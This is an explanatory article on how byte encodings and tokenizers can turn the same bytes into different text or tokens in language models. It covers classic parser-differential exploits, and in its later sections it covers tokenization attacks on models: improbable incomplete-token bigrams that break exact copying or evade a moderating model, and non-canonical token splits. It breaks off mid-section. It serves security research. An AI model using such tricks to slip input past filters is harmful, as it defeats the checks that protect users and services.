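# Tokenizer and byte-level ambiguity as a security weakness in language and multimodal models

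## How do bytes become what a model reads?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes with numbers, so other software must first convert a typed message, file or web page into numbers. A decoder turns the stored bytes into characters, and a tokenizer splits the characters into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number. Multimodal models, which also accept pictures and sound, rely on similar chains of software. Every step follows a convention, but most steps have more than one convention in use, so two programs can get different content from the same bytes. The result is usually no worse than a garbled name or a crash. It is more serious when one program is a filter and the other prepares the model's input, because the filter may pass one text while the model receives another.

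The input pipeline decodes bytes into text, normalises and then pre-tokenizes the text, splits it into tokens, looks up each token's id, and converts the ids into vectors. The model's output then goes through some of these steps in reverse.

### Bytes, code points and encodings

A byte is eight bits, which represent a number from 0 to 255. Programmers write it as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF. To read bytes as text, a program needs an encoding, which is a rule that maps characters to bytes and back. Nearly all current software follows the Unicode standard, which assigns each character a number called a code point, from U+0000 to U+10FFFF. The code point for "é" is U+00E9. Separate encodings then map code points to bytes.

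The most common encoding, UTF-8, carries about 99% of web pages. It spends one to four bytes on a character, and the first bits of the first byte tell a decoder how many to expect. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, a formal study of how tokenizers treat bytes, reproduce the layout from the Unicode Standard:

| Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx |
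| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110yyyyy 10xxxxxx |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110zzzz 10yyyyyy 10xxxxxx |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110uuu 10uuzzzz 10yyyyyy 10xxxxxx |

The letters stand for the bits of the code point, and the fixed ones and zeros mark each byte's role. The first row matches ASCII, the old American code for unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, so a plain English file has the same bytes in ASCII and UTF-8. A byte that begins with 10 can only continue a character. Sequences that break such rules are ill-formed UTF-8 and don't represent any text, but programs differ in how they handle them.

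UTF-16, which Java and Windows use, works in units of two bytes. More than 60,000 of the most common characters take a single unit, whose value is the code point. The remaining million or so take two units from a range that Unicode reserves for these pairs. Latin-1 is older and much smaller. It uses one byte per character, with the byte's value equal to the code point, and covers the languages of Western Europe. Decoders that accept every byte as Latin-1 never report an error, even when the text is in another encoding and the characters come out wrong.

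The name "Latin-1" has more than one meaning. Browsers follow the WHATWG standard *Encoding*, which uses "latin1" and "ascii" as labels for a third encoding, windows-1252. A browser therefore shows the byte 0x80 as a euro sign under either label. The original Latin-1 document assigned no character to that byte, and software outside the web may throw an error or produce an invisible control character instead.

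### Byte order

A two-byte number can be stored with its most significant byte first (big-endian) or last (little-endian). UTF-8 avoids this ambiguity because it defines the order of its individual bytes. UTF-16 text can use either order, and a byte order mark, the code point U+FEFF at the start of the text, usually indicates which. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, the mark appears as FE FF in a big-endian file and FF FE in a little-endian one. A program that assumes the wrong order reads U+FFFE, which is not a character, so it can detect the error and swap the bytes. UTF-8 files may also start with the mark, encoded as EF BB BF, but there it only identifies the encoding as UTF-8.

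Many UTF-16 files have no byte order mark. The Unicode Consortium prescribes big-endian as the default for these files, but WHATWG makes "utf-16" a label for the little-endian form. Two programs that follow different published standards can therefore decode the same bytes, under the same label, into different characters.

The standards also disagree on what to do when a byte order mark is present. WHATWG lets the mark override any label that came with the file, for compatibility with existing web pages, and concedes that this violates the meaning of HTTP's content-type header. The Unicode Consortium forbids the mark in text whose byte order is already declared, and treats a U+FEFF found there as content, an invisible zero-width space.

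### Two bytes, many readings

The bytes C3 A9 show how far the readings can diverge.

| Reading | Result | The same text stored as UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | é (U+00E9) | C3 A9 |
| Latin-1 | Ã© (U+00C3, U+00A9) | C3 83 C2 A9 |
| UTF-16, big-endian | 쎩 (U+C3A9), a syllable of Hangul, the Korean script | EC 8E A9 |
| UTF-16, little-endian | ꧃ (U+A9C3), a punctuation sign of the Javanese script | EA A7 83 |
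| Unsigned 16-bit integer | 50089 (big-endian) or 43459 (little-endian) | |
| Signed 16-bit audio sample | −15447 (big-endian) or −22077 (little-endian) | |

The first row follows from the bytes in binary, 11000011 10101001. In UTF-8, the prefix 110 marks the start of a two-byte character and the prefix 10 marks a continuation byte. Removing the prefixes leaves 00011 and 101001, which join to form 11101001 after dropping the leading zeros, or E9 in hexadecimal. Latin-1 reads each byte as a separate character. UTF-16 reads both bytes as one number, whose value depends on the byte order.

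The integer also depends on the byte order. C3 is 195 and A9 is 169, so the big-endian value is 195 × 256 + 169 = 50089 and the little-endian value is 169 × 256 + 195 = 43459. Uncompressed audio commonly stores loudness at each instant as a signed number, where values from 32768 upwards represent negative numbers. Subtracting 65536 converts the two values to −15447 and −22077, which are about 47% and 67% of the minimum, −32768.

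The two bytes alone give no reason to choose one row over another. Software chooses based on a label, a byte order mark, a default or a guess, and later stages rely on that choice. The last column shows the bytes that would reach a tokenizer built for UTF-8, which differ for each of the four text readings. Misreading UTF-8 as Latin-1 also lengthens the text. It turns the two bytes of "é" into four, and repeating the mistake would turn them into eight.

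### Normalisation and pre-tokenization

Two programs that decode text the same way can still hold different code points for what a reader would call the same text. Unicode has a single code point for "é", but a plain "e" followed by the combining accent U+0301 displays identically. The Hangul syllable in the table can also be written as three separate letters (U+110A, U+1167, U+11B0). Normalisation rewrites such variants into one form. NFC combines the parts into single characters where it can, and NFD takes them apart. NFKC does the same as NFC and also replaces look-alike variants, such as full-width Latin letters, with the plain ones. Some tokenizers normalise their input, while others leave the code points unchanged.

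It is not always easy to find out which of these a given model does. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, a position paper on tokenizer design, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should record decisions such as normalisation and boundary rules. They complain that opaque design and poor documentation are common. Many developers reuse a tokenizer from an earlier model.

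Pre-tokenization then cuts the text into short stretches, usually at whitespace, and the main algorithm works separately within each one. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) lists cases where this helps little. Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and programmers often strip the spaces from code to make files smaller. This also raises a small security concern, since a hypothetical system that relied on short stretches might be open to denial of service if an attacker sent it a very long one.

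### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method adapted from data compression. Training starts from single symbols. The algorithm counts all neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size. This produces a list of merges in order of priority, which the software applies to tokenize new text.

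Berglund and van der Merwe work through a toy list of four merges:

| Priority | Merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | a + b → ab |
| 2 | a + bc → abc |
| 3 | b + c → bc |
| 4 | ab + c → abc |

At each step the tokenizer takes the highest-priority merge that fits anywhere in the string and applies it at the leftmost place. The string "abcbcab" goes through these stages:

| Merge applied | Tokens |
|---|---|
| none yet | a · b · c · b · c · a · b |
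| a + b | ab · c · b · c · a · b |
| a + b | ab · c · b · c · ab |
| b + c | ab · c · bc · ab |
| ab + c | abc · bc · ab |

No further merge applies, so the string becomes three tokens. The merge with priority 2 never applied because it requires an "a" directly before a "bc", and every "a" had already merged with a "b" by the time a "bc" existed.

On real text, a tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. In Berglund and van der Merwe's examples, its tokenizer keeps every word of "taking a ride on a boat" whole but splits "vessel" into "ves" and "sel".

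Implementations of the definition can split the same string differently. SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, looks for the highest-ranked merge again after every step, while Hugging Face's Python tokenizer for GPT-2 keeps applying one merge until it no longer fits. If the merge list ranks ab + a above a + b, the first procedure splits "abababa" into aba · b · aba and the second splits it into ab · ab · aba. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that the two always agree if every longer piece in a merge is the product of an earlier merge. Lists learned from text have that property, so the difference mostly matters for lists that somebody has edited or built by hand.

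Tokenizing a text in parts can produce different tokens from tokenizing it whole. With the four-merge list, "abc" becomes one token, but "ab" and "c" tokenized separately and then joined remain two. Both sequences spell the same string, but the model receives them as different inputs. The sequence that the algorithm produces from the whole string is the canonical tokenization, and any other valid split is non-canonical. Firestone and colleagues show that no tokenizer that cuts text into pieces can avoid this difference between parts and whole in general.

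Two other methods are widely used. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses merges by how much they raise the likelihood of the training text, not by raw frequency. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes pieces that contribute little to that likelihood, and it can split one string in several valid ways.

### Which symbols the merging starts from

The toy example began with letters, but a real tokenizer must cover every character in Unicode. Starting from characters would take thousands of initial entries and still miss some characters. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes instead. Its vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes, so it can encode any input, and the merges build longer byte strings from them.

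A byte-level tokenizer merges bytes without regard to character boundaries, so its tokens are arbitrary byte strings that need not be whole characters. Firestone and colleagues show how an OpenAI vocabulary splits the opening of the *Rigveda* in Devanagari script. The first letter, अ, is E0 A4 85 in UTF-8, and the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, neither of which is a character. The excerpt's nine code points become twelve tokens. The vocabulary of the Chinese model Qwen3 tokenizes two words of Serbian Cyrillic without splitting any character.

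A byte-fallback tokenizer represents text with tokens of one or more whole characters, and uses single-byte tokens only for characters missing from its vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 uses this type of tokenizer. When Firestone and colleagues gave the tokenizer an Old Church Slavonic word containing a letter known from a single manuscript, it encoded that letter as three single-byte tokens and the rest of the word as ordinary text tokens.

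They also sorted the open and commercial model families by type:

| Byte-level | Byte-fallback |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models since GPT-2 | Llama 1 and 2 |
| Llama 3 | Mistral and Mixtral |
| Qwen, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Gemma 1, 2 and 3 |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | Phi-3 |
| Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4 | |
| Cohere R and R+ | |
| Stable LM, CodeGen | |

In its third generation, Meta's Llama switched from SentencePiece to a vocabulary derived from OpenAI's. Microsoft's Phi-3 uses Llama 2's vocabulary, unlike the rest of the Phi family. A tool tested on one version of a model may therefore have to handle a different kind of token in the next.

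The way byte-level vocabularies are stored can mislead anyone who inspects them. GPT-2's vocabulary file is UTF-8 text, which cannot hold fragments of characters directly, so its designers mapped each of the 256 bytes to a printable character. Most printable Latin-1 bytes map to themselves, so the token for "é" appears in the file as "Ã©". This matches the Latin-1 misreading in the table above, but here the mapping is deliberate and the tokenizer reverses it.

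Some research models read bytes directly, without a tokenizer. Alqahtani and colleagues cite one that groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are, and they note that the approach requires longer sequences and more computation. Such a model has no merge list that could be mismatched, but it still depends on whatever software chose the encoding of the bytes.

### Token ids, vectors and control tokens

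Each entry in the vocabulary has a number, its token id, and the tokenizer gives the model a list of these ids. The model first looks up each id in a table with one row per token, taking row *i* as the input vector for id *i*. In the smallest GPT-2, this table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The model also needs each token's position in the sequence, which GPT-2 supplies by adding a second vector to the first. Training sets the values in the rows, but the ids are arbitrary labels, so tokens 1000 and 1001 may have nothing in common.

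After the lookup, the vectors do not record which bytes the text came from or which encoding a decoder assumed. A model may detect that a passage looks garbled, but it cannot go back to the file and decode it with a different encoding.

Some ids are reserved to signal structure rather than stand for text. These are called control tokens, or special tokens. GPT-2's 50,257 entries consist of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one control token that marks the end of a document. Chat models have more control tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of the user's turn. The tokenizer inserts control tokens separately instead of forming them through merges. They usually also have written names so that programmers can refer to them in a string.

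A chat template uses these markers to turn a conversation into one token sequence. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. The template, typically a short program that ships with the tokenizer, surrounds each message with the markers for its role and joins the messages in order. It ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end-of-turn marker.

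The model therefore has only the token sequence and its training to distinguish a developer's instructions from a stranger's email. In many implementations, the template first produces a string with the control tokens written out by name, and the tokenizer then has to recognise them among the ordinary text.

### From output tokens back to text

The model's output is again a series of token ids. Software looks up the byte string for each id, joins the strings, and decodes the result as UTF-8. The joined bytes are the same whether a program joins all the tokens at once or in batches. Decoding in batches can change the result, as Firestone and colleagues prove, because a batch may end in the middle of a character. If a program cuts the *Rigveda* line after its fifth token and decodes the two parts separately, the letter न is lost because the cut separates two of its three bytes from the third.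 Decoders commonly replace bytes they cannot decode with U+FFFD, the replacement character.

Chat interfaces run into this constantly because they display an answer while the model is still writing it. In 2023, a user of Hugging Face's serving software reported missing and garbled characters in streamed output. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, three other programs for running models, had the same fault for the same reason. The common fix is to keep all the tokens, decode them again as each new one arrives, and hold back the newest text while it ends in a replacement character. With the *Rigveda* line, the program shows nothing when E0 A4 arrives, then shows अ when 85 arrives.

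### When an ambiguity is exploitable

Security engineers call it a parser differential when two programs interpret the same input differently. It matters for security when one program checks the input and the other acts on it. Most of the differences described so far are a nuisance at worst, but an ambiguity is exploitable when an attacker can supply the input, two readers interpret it differently, and something that matters depends on the difference. The readers may be two programs, two versions of one program, or a person and a model.

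An older web attack, reported in 2011 and described by WHATWG, meets all of these conditions. It targeted data in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks to show where each value ends. The attacker controlled one value in a file encoded in Shift_JIS, a Japanese encoding in which many characters take two bytes. The program that wrote the file let through the first byte of a two-byte character without its second. The program that read the file combined that byte with the quotation mark after it and replaced both with a single U+FFFD. The value no longer ended where the writer had ended it, which changed the structure of everything after it. Decoders that follow the standard must now keep the quotation mark, except at the very end of the input in one Chinese encoding.

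Users could trigger the 2023 streaming fault with text they supplied. Decoding the answer in batches then gave a different result from decoding it all at once, but the difference affected only whether the answer was legible.

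## When do the same bytes become different characters?

A plain text file usually doesn't record its encoding. The program that opens it relies on a label from elsewhere, such as the header a web server sends with a page, or falls back on a default. If the label is wrong or missing, the program may misread the file without reporting an error, as happens when it reads UTF-8 as Latin-1. Reading Latin-1 as UTF-8 usually causes an error, because text in other encodings tends to break the rules of UTF-8.

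A file stores the word "café" and a closing quotation mark in Latin-1 as 63 61 66 E9 22. A UTF-8 decoder correctly reads the first three bytes as "caf". The fourth, E9, is 11101001 in binary, and the prefix 1110 marks the start of a three-byte character. The next byte should begin with 10, but 22 is 00100010, so the E9 is ill-formed. Other encodings can be incompatible in the same way. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of E0 30, which is "à0" in Latin-1 but invalid in Shift_JIS.

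Mislabelled text can also affect a model before anyone uses the model. Alqahtani and colleagues list encoding errors among the causes of anomalous tokens, which stay in the vocabulary through training and deployment.

### Fail, drop or replace

Firestone and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle bytes that do not fit: a program can fail, drop them or replace them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI) also lists decoders that reread the bytes in another encoding, often Latin-1. The bytes 63 61 66 E9 22 can therefore produce at least five results:

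| Treatment of E9 | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Fail | none, only an error |
| Drop | caf" |
| Replace | caf�" |
| Reread as Latin-1 | café" |
| Replace together with the next byte | caf� |

Stopping with an error is the simplest treatment, but one bad byte then makes the whole file unreadable. Browsers instead replace bad bytes and show the rest of the page. Replacement leaves a visible mark but erases the original byte, so two file names that differ only in their bad bytes become identical, and a program can no longer use the result to find either file. Rereading the bytes as Latin-1 recovers the right word here only because Latin-1 is the right guess.

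In the last row, as in the JSON attack from 2011, the decoder removes a valid quotation mark that may end a value. The Unicode Consortium describes three safe alternatives. A decoder can stop with an error, end the bad sequence before any byte that is a valid character or could start one, or report the first byte as an error and resume at the second.

Decoders that follow these rules may still write different numbers of replacement characters. Version 9.0 of the Unicode Standard let a decoder treat several bad bytes as one error or as several, according to hsivonen.fi's *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?* Two programs could therefore decode the same bytes into strings of different lengths. This is harmless unless one program passes character positions to the other, for instance to mark a passage for removal.

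### Why dropping is dangerous

Dropping bad bytes gives the cleanest-looking text, but it can undo an earlier security check. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a gateway blocks messages that contain the word "delete". An attacker sends "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter, a code point that Unicode will never assign to a character. The gateway finds no match and passes the message on. If a later program drops the X, the message contains "delete", and nothing checks it again. If the program replaced the X instead, the text would become "de�lete", which still doesn't match.

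The example comes from *Unicode Security Considerations*, which the Consortium has not maintained since 2014, although the current standard still refers to it. Ill-formed bytes carry the same risk. *Conformance*, a chapter of the current standard, strongly discourages programs from silently ignoring them, because the text on either side can join and "take a new meaning". It describes this as especially dangerous in formats that carry program code, such as JavaScript.

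The standard used to list filtering out a bad byte as one way to handle it. In 2018, the Unicode Consortium received a proposal to delete that option and add a warning, and the current text reflects both changes.

Python can preserve a byte it cannot decode by storing it as a reserved code point and restoring the original byte when it writes the text out. This is reversible only if the program uses the same encoding in both directions. With a different encoding, the reserved code point might turn into a slash or another sensitive character that was never in the input, so no earlier check could have found it. The Unicode Consortium thought problems unlikely if programs use the mechanism as intended in Python, but warned against wider use.

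### Conversions that attackers have exploited

The best-known precedent comes from UTF-8, whose layout can encode the same code point at more than one length. The backslash, U+005C, is normally the single byte 5C. The bytes C1 9C are 11000001 10011100 in binary, and removing the prefixes 110 and 10 leaves 00001 and 011100, which together are 5C with extra zeros in front. Engineers call the two-byte encoding an overlong, or non-shortest, form.

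A backslash in a file path can give access to other directories, so a gatekeeper may reject any path that contains one. If the gatekeeper looks only for the byte 5C and a later component accepts the overlong form, the backslash gets through. The Unicode Consortium cites a Microsoft security bulletin from 2000 on this kind of flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. The Consortium changed the definition of UTF-8 in Unicode 3.1 to forbid programs from interpreting overlong forms.

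The current definition of UTF-8 excludes overlong forms by restricting which bytes can appear and where. C0 and C1 never occur because they could only start overlong forms. For the same reason, the byte after E0 must be at least A0, and the byte after F0 must be at least 90. F5 to FF never occur either, because Unicode ends at U+10FFFF. That leaves 243 of the 256 byte values. Attacks with ill-formed text continued after the definition was tightened, and the Unicode Consortium's security report mentions a 2009 authentication bypass in IIS.

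More recent attacks have exploited Best-Fit, a character conversion that Microsoft deliberately built into Windows. Older Windows programs use regional encodings called code pages. If a program receives a character that its code page lacks, Windows may substitute a similar-looking one, and the substitute depends on the code page. In the conference talk *WorstFit*, Tsai (2024) gave the example of the yen sign, which becomes a backslash under the Japanese code page and a capital Y under the Eastern European one, but stays a yen sign under others. The same input can therefore be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another.

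DEVCORE, a security company, described a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, in *Security Alert* (June 2024). The flaw affected Windows servers that ran PHP in CGI mode. PHP already had a protection against a 2012 vulnerability that let attackers add their own options to the command that starts PHP. Its developers had not noticed Windows' Best-Fit character conversion, so attackers could use a character that Windows converted after PHP's check, and run their own code on the server without an account. SonicWall, another security company, reported in *Windows PHP Servers in CGI Mode Vulnerable to Exploitation (CVE-2024-4577)* that attackers were already using the flaw, and gave its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

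In their written account, *WorstFit*, Tsai and Splitline (2025) turned Best-Fit into practical attacks on many well-known applications. They trace the problem to a combination of compilers, the standard C and C++ software and developers' mistakes, and discuss how hard it was to get fixes into open-source projects.

Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a flaw from early 2025 that let text containing invalid UTF-8 get past a defence against SQL injection in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Applications often insert users' text into database commands, and in SQL injection that text acts as a command itself. To prevent this, applications first pass the text through an escaping function that neutralises quotation marks. PostgreSQL's escaping functions handled invalid UTF-8 differently from psql, its command-line tool, so escaped text could still inject a command. Because psql can also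 run operating system commands, an attacker could then take control of the server.

The security company Rapid7 found the flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-access products. In every scenario it tested, exploiting the BeyondTrust vulnerability also required exploiting the PostgreSQL one. Security Affairs' *Experts discovered PostgreSQL flaw chained with BeyondTrust zeroday in targeted attacks* presents this combination as one attackers used, but Rapid7's claim is based on its own tests. BeyondTrust's December 2024 patch blocked both exploits in its products, but PostgreSQL itself remained vulnerable until 13 February 2025, 17 days after Rapid7 first reported the flaw.

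PostgreSQL's official advisory, *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), limits the main problem to applications that use the escaped text to build input for psql. It also describes a variant in which the client uses BIG5, an encoding for traditional Chinese, and the server uses one of two other encodings. The workaround in the GCVE vulnerability record (2025) is to confirm that the input is valid in its encoding before escaping it.

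### Language models can generate ill-formed text

In the PostgreSQL case, the invalid bytes came from an attacker. A language model can also generate them without any attack. Firestone and colleagues prove that this is possible for every vocabulary with at least one ill-formed token. Suppose that the vocabulary contains the token E0 A4, the first two bytes of a three-byte character. The model can output any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including one that consists of E0 A4 alone, and that output is ill-formed. In symbols, let V be the vocabulary, V\* the set of all sequences that it can form, and Y\* the set of all well-formed UTF-8 strings:

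V ⊄ Y\* implies V\* ⊄ Y\*

The theorem also covers byte-fallback tokenizers, because their single-byte tokens from 0x80 upwards are ill-formed on their own. The proof shows only that ill-formed output is possible, not how often it occurs, and a trained model may assign it a very low probability.

A vocabulary made only of whole characters would avoid the problem, but it would have to be very large. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of characters in Unicode 16 as 154,998. That is more than the roughly 151,000 entries in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, which also has to hold words. An earlier version of *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* (Firestone and colleagues) states that a vocabulary smaller than Unicode must either leave some input without a token or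 allow invalid output.

Some tokenizers have no token for some of the 256 byte values. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes three with this problem. They were trained on English text, and the training software only added bytes that occurred in its sample. When text contains a missing byte, the tokenizer must fail, drop the byte or replace it.

Programs that receive a model's output often assume it is valid UTF-8 and may break when it isn't. Firestone and colleagues consider the Unicode Consortium's warning about joined text particularly relevant to software that runs code written by a model. They raise this as a risk but do not demonstrate an attack.

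### Decoding tokens in pieces

Firestone and colleagues' next theorem states formally why decoding in pieces can change the text. Write d(x) for the text that a decoder produces from the bytes x. Decoding in pieces would be safe if d were a homomorphism, meaning that d(xy) always equalled d(x) followed by d(y). But when x = E0 A4 and y = 85, decoding them together gives अ, while decoding them separately gives two replacement characters. Encoding doesn't have this problem, because each character has the same bytes regardless of the characters around it.

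The opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, appears on the screen as follows when software applies the common streaming fix to its twelve tokens:

| Token | Bytes | New text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 A4 | none |
| 2 | 85 | अ |
| 3 | E0 A4 | none |
| 4 | 97 | ग |
| 5 | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | none |
| 6 | A8 | the sign U+094D, then न |
| 7 | E0 A4 BF E0 A4 | none |
| 8 | AE | the vowel sign U+093F, then म |
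| 9 | E0 A5 80 | the vowel sign U+0940 |
| 10 | E0 A4 | none |
| 11 | B3 | ळ |
| 12 | E0 A5 87 | the vowel sign U+0947 |

Token 5 contains a complete character, U+094D, which joins ग to the next consonant. The software still holds this character back because the token also contains the first two bytes of न. The text appears in full once the later tokens arrive.

The fix fails if a program applies it separately to the first five tokens and the other seven. The first part produces अग and never displays U+094D. The second part starts with the stray byte A8 and produces �िमीळे. If another program joins the parts and drops the replacement character, the result is अगिमीळे. In Latin letters, *agnimīḷe* ("I praise Agni") has become *agimīḷe*, and nothing in the text indicates that a letter is missing. The fix therefore requires one program to keep the tokens until it has decoded them. It also can't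 distinguish an unfinished character from a U+FFFD that the model generated as ordinary text, so it delays both.

Hugging Face's serving software was the first of the four engines to need this fix, followed by vLLM and OpenLLM later in 2023 and SGLang in 2024. These were reliability failures, but the fault could become exploitable if a filter checked the streamed text while another program acted on the complete version.

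### Constraining output at the level of bytes

Some applications need output in a strict format, such as valid program code. Grammar-constrained generation enforces the format by ruling out, before each step, any token the grammar doesn't allow next. Firestone and colleagues found that two such tools, Synchromesh and SynCode, had problems with grammars that contained emojis or mathematical symbols, because the tools checked whole characters while the models generated pieces of characters.

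The symbol ∀ ("for all"), used in the proof language Lean, consists of the bytes E2 88 80, which a tokenizer may split into E2 88 and 80. After the first token, a character-level checker has no complete character to compare with the grammar. A byte-level checker treats the grammar as rules about bytes, so it can accept E2 88 as the start of ∀ and then allow 80.

Firestone and colleagues replaced SynCode's character-level rules with byte-level ones in version 0.3.0. They compared it with version 0.2.0 on 100 tweets, asking a model to answer each with exactly one of three emojis. The old version crashed on all 100, while the new one never crashed and raised accuracy from 0% to 62%.

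The crash rate measures the repair better than accuracy does, because accuracy also depends on whether the model chose the emoji that the dataset pairs with the tweet. Random guessing among three emoji would be right about a third of the time. The experimenters wrote the grammar themselves, so the test showed a reliability failure. But in a public service, a user who could trigger the crash on demand might be able to interrupt the service for others.

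### Pairs of incomplete tokens

Tokens that contain parts of characters can cause errors inside the model even when the bytes are valid and the decoder works correctly. Land and Bartolo point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate products of its merges, so fragments of characters remain in the vocabulary. Jang and colleagues call these fragments incomplete tokens. A fragment can only occur next to tokens that supply its missing bytes, and its meaning depends on them. The bytes E0 A4, for instance, can begin any of 64 code points. Jang and colleagues suspected that models come to rely on a fragment's usual neighbours and fail when it appears beside an unfamiliar token.

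To test this, they looked for "improbable bigrams", pairs of incomplete tokens that together form valid text but mix writing systems, which makes them unlikely to occur in training data. They also checked that each model's tokenizer produces the pair from the text, so an ordinary user could cause it by typing. Depending on the model, between about 36,000 and 1.48 million pairs of incomplete tokens form valid text, though not all of them mix writing systems.

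The experiment used five models released in 2024. Under-trained tokens can cause similar failures, so Jang and colleagues discarded the half of each vocabulary that seemed least trained. They then built 100 improbable bigrams for each model except Mistral-Nemo, which had 71. They tested each bigram with four prompts meant to make the model repeat it: a direct request, two questions about its meaning, and a short Python program that printed it as a username. They counted a bigram as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four.

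They compared these results with those for pairs of complete tokens trained to a similar degree. They also retested the models on the original phrases, this time split at character boundaries.

| Model | Incomplete tokens in the vocabulary | Failures with improbable bigrams | Failures with complete tokens | Failures with the same phrases split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,224 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
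| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 1,222 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,320 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,307 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 2,956 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The difference between improbable bigrams and complete tokens is large in every model. Mixed scripts could explain part of it, since the procedure matched the pairs by training, not by writing system. The last column controls for this because the text is identical and only the tokens differ. Four of the five models did better with the alternative split, even though it ought to be harder, as it uses more tokens and the tokenizer would never produce it. In those models, at least, the incomplete tokens appear to cause much of the trouble.

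Command-R did slightly worse with the alternative split. All 100 of its phrases contained Hebrew characters, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. To check whether this combination was the cause, Jang and colleagues tested 38 Hebrew-Korean phrases on Llama 3.1. The alternative split reduced failures there from 32 to 20, so the language combination is unlikely to explain Command-R's result. Command-R's vocabulary is nearly twice as large as most of the others, but they did not test whether that was the reason.

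The study Jang and colleagues published at a conference in November 2025 still used these five models, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. They measured whether a model could repeat a phrase, which is narrower than the usual sense of "hallucination", a confident false statement. They also saw some confident false statements, but could not assess them systematically across so many languages.

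A failure to repeat text can still do damage if a model has to copy a variable name or a database value exactly. Jang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could choose a username that a moderating model cannot reproduce, or identify the model behind an anonymous service by its characteristic failures. They tested neither attack, but their experiment shows that a user can trigger this reliability failure on purpose, which makes an exploit plausible where a system depends on exact copying.

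## What happens when one string is split into tokens in different ways?

The same string can reach a model as different sequences of tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] spells the same word with different token ids. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses this example to introduce non-canonical tokenization. The split [p, enguin] is canonical, while [peng, uin] is non-canonical because the tokenizer itself never produces it.

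Most strings have many non-canonical splits. A word of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are up to 2^(n−1) ways to split the word. "Penguin" has seven letters and six gaps, which gives at most 2^6 = 64 splits:

| Number of tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible splits | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

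"Penguin" can be split in 64 ways only if the vocabulary contains every possible piece, and real vocabularies lack some. The maximum number of splits doubles with each added character. A 100-character sentence has up to 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, so researchers can only test a sample of them. To compare splits, Geh and colleagues count the tokens that a split doesn't share with the canonical one, so [peng, uin] has a distance of 2.

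### What a model does with an unfamiliar split

A simple test for a non-canonical sequence is to decode it into text, tokenize the text again and compare the result with the original. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, call a token sequence t invalid if

encode(decode(t)) ≠ t

They illustrate the consequences with a vocabulary of three tokens, AA, A and B, and a tokenizer that always takes the longest match. It splits "AAB" into AA · B. The sequence A · A · B spells the same string but fails the test, because in this tokenizer's output the token A can be followed only by B. A second A would have joined the first to make AA.

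A model that learns this pattern perfectly will always predict B after the token A, even if the original text often continues with another A. More training data doesn't help, because all of it follows the same pattern. Users can run into a similar problem when they end a prompt mid-word, because the model has rarely seen the first half of that word as a token followed by the rest.

Phan and colleagues prove that an invalid sequence has zero probability in the tokenized training data, so the data doesn't define what should come next. They conclude that models may not work as expected on such input. But a trained network computes an output for any sequence of ids, and the proof doesn't show what that output will be.

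Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models, meaning models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. They ran 20 benchmarks with the canonical tokens, with random splits and with every character as a separate token. The table gives the average share of its original performance that each model kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
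|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score from 86.4 to 84.6 but OLMo's from 77.0 to 39.6. The experiment covered only some of the possible splits, because it cut canonical tokens into smaller pieces but never moved a boundary, as [peng, uin] does.

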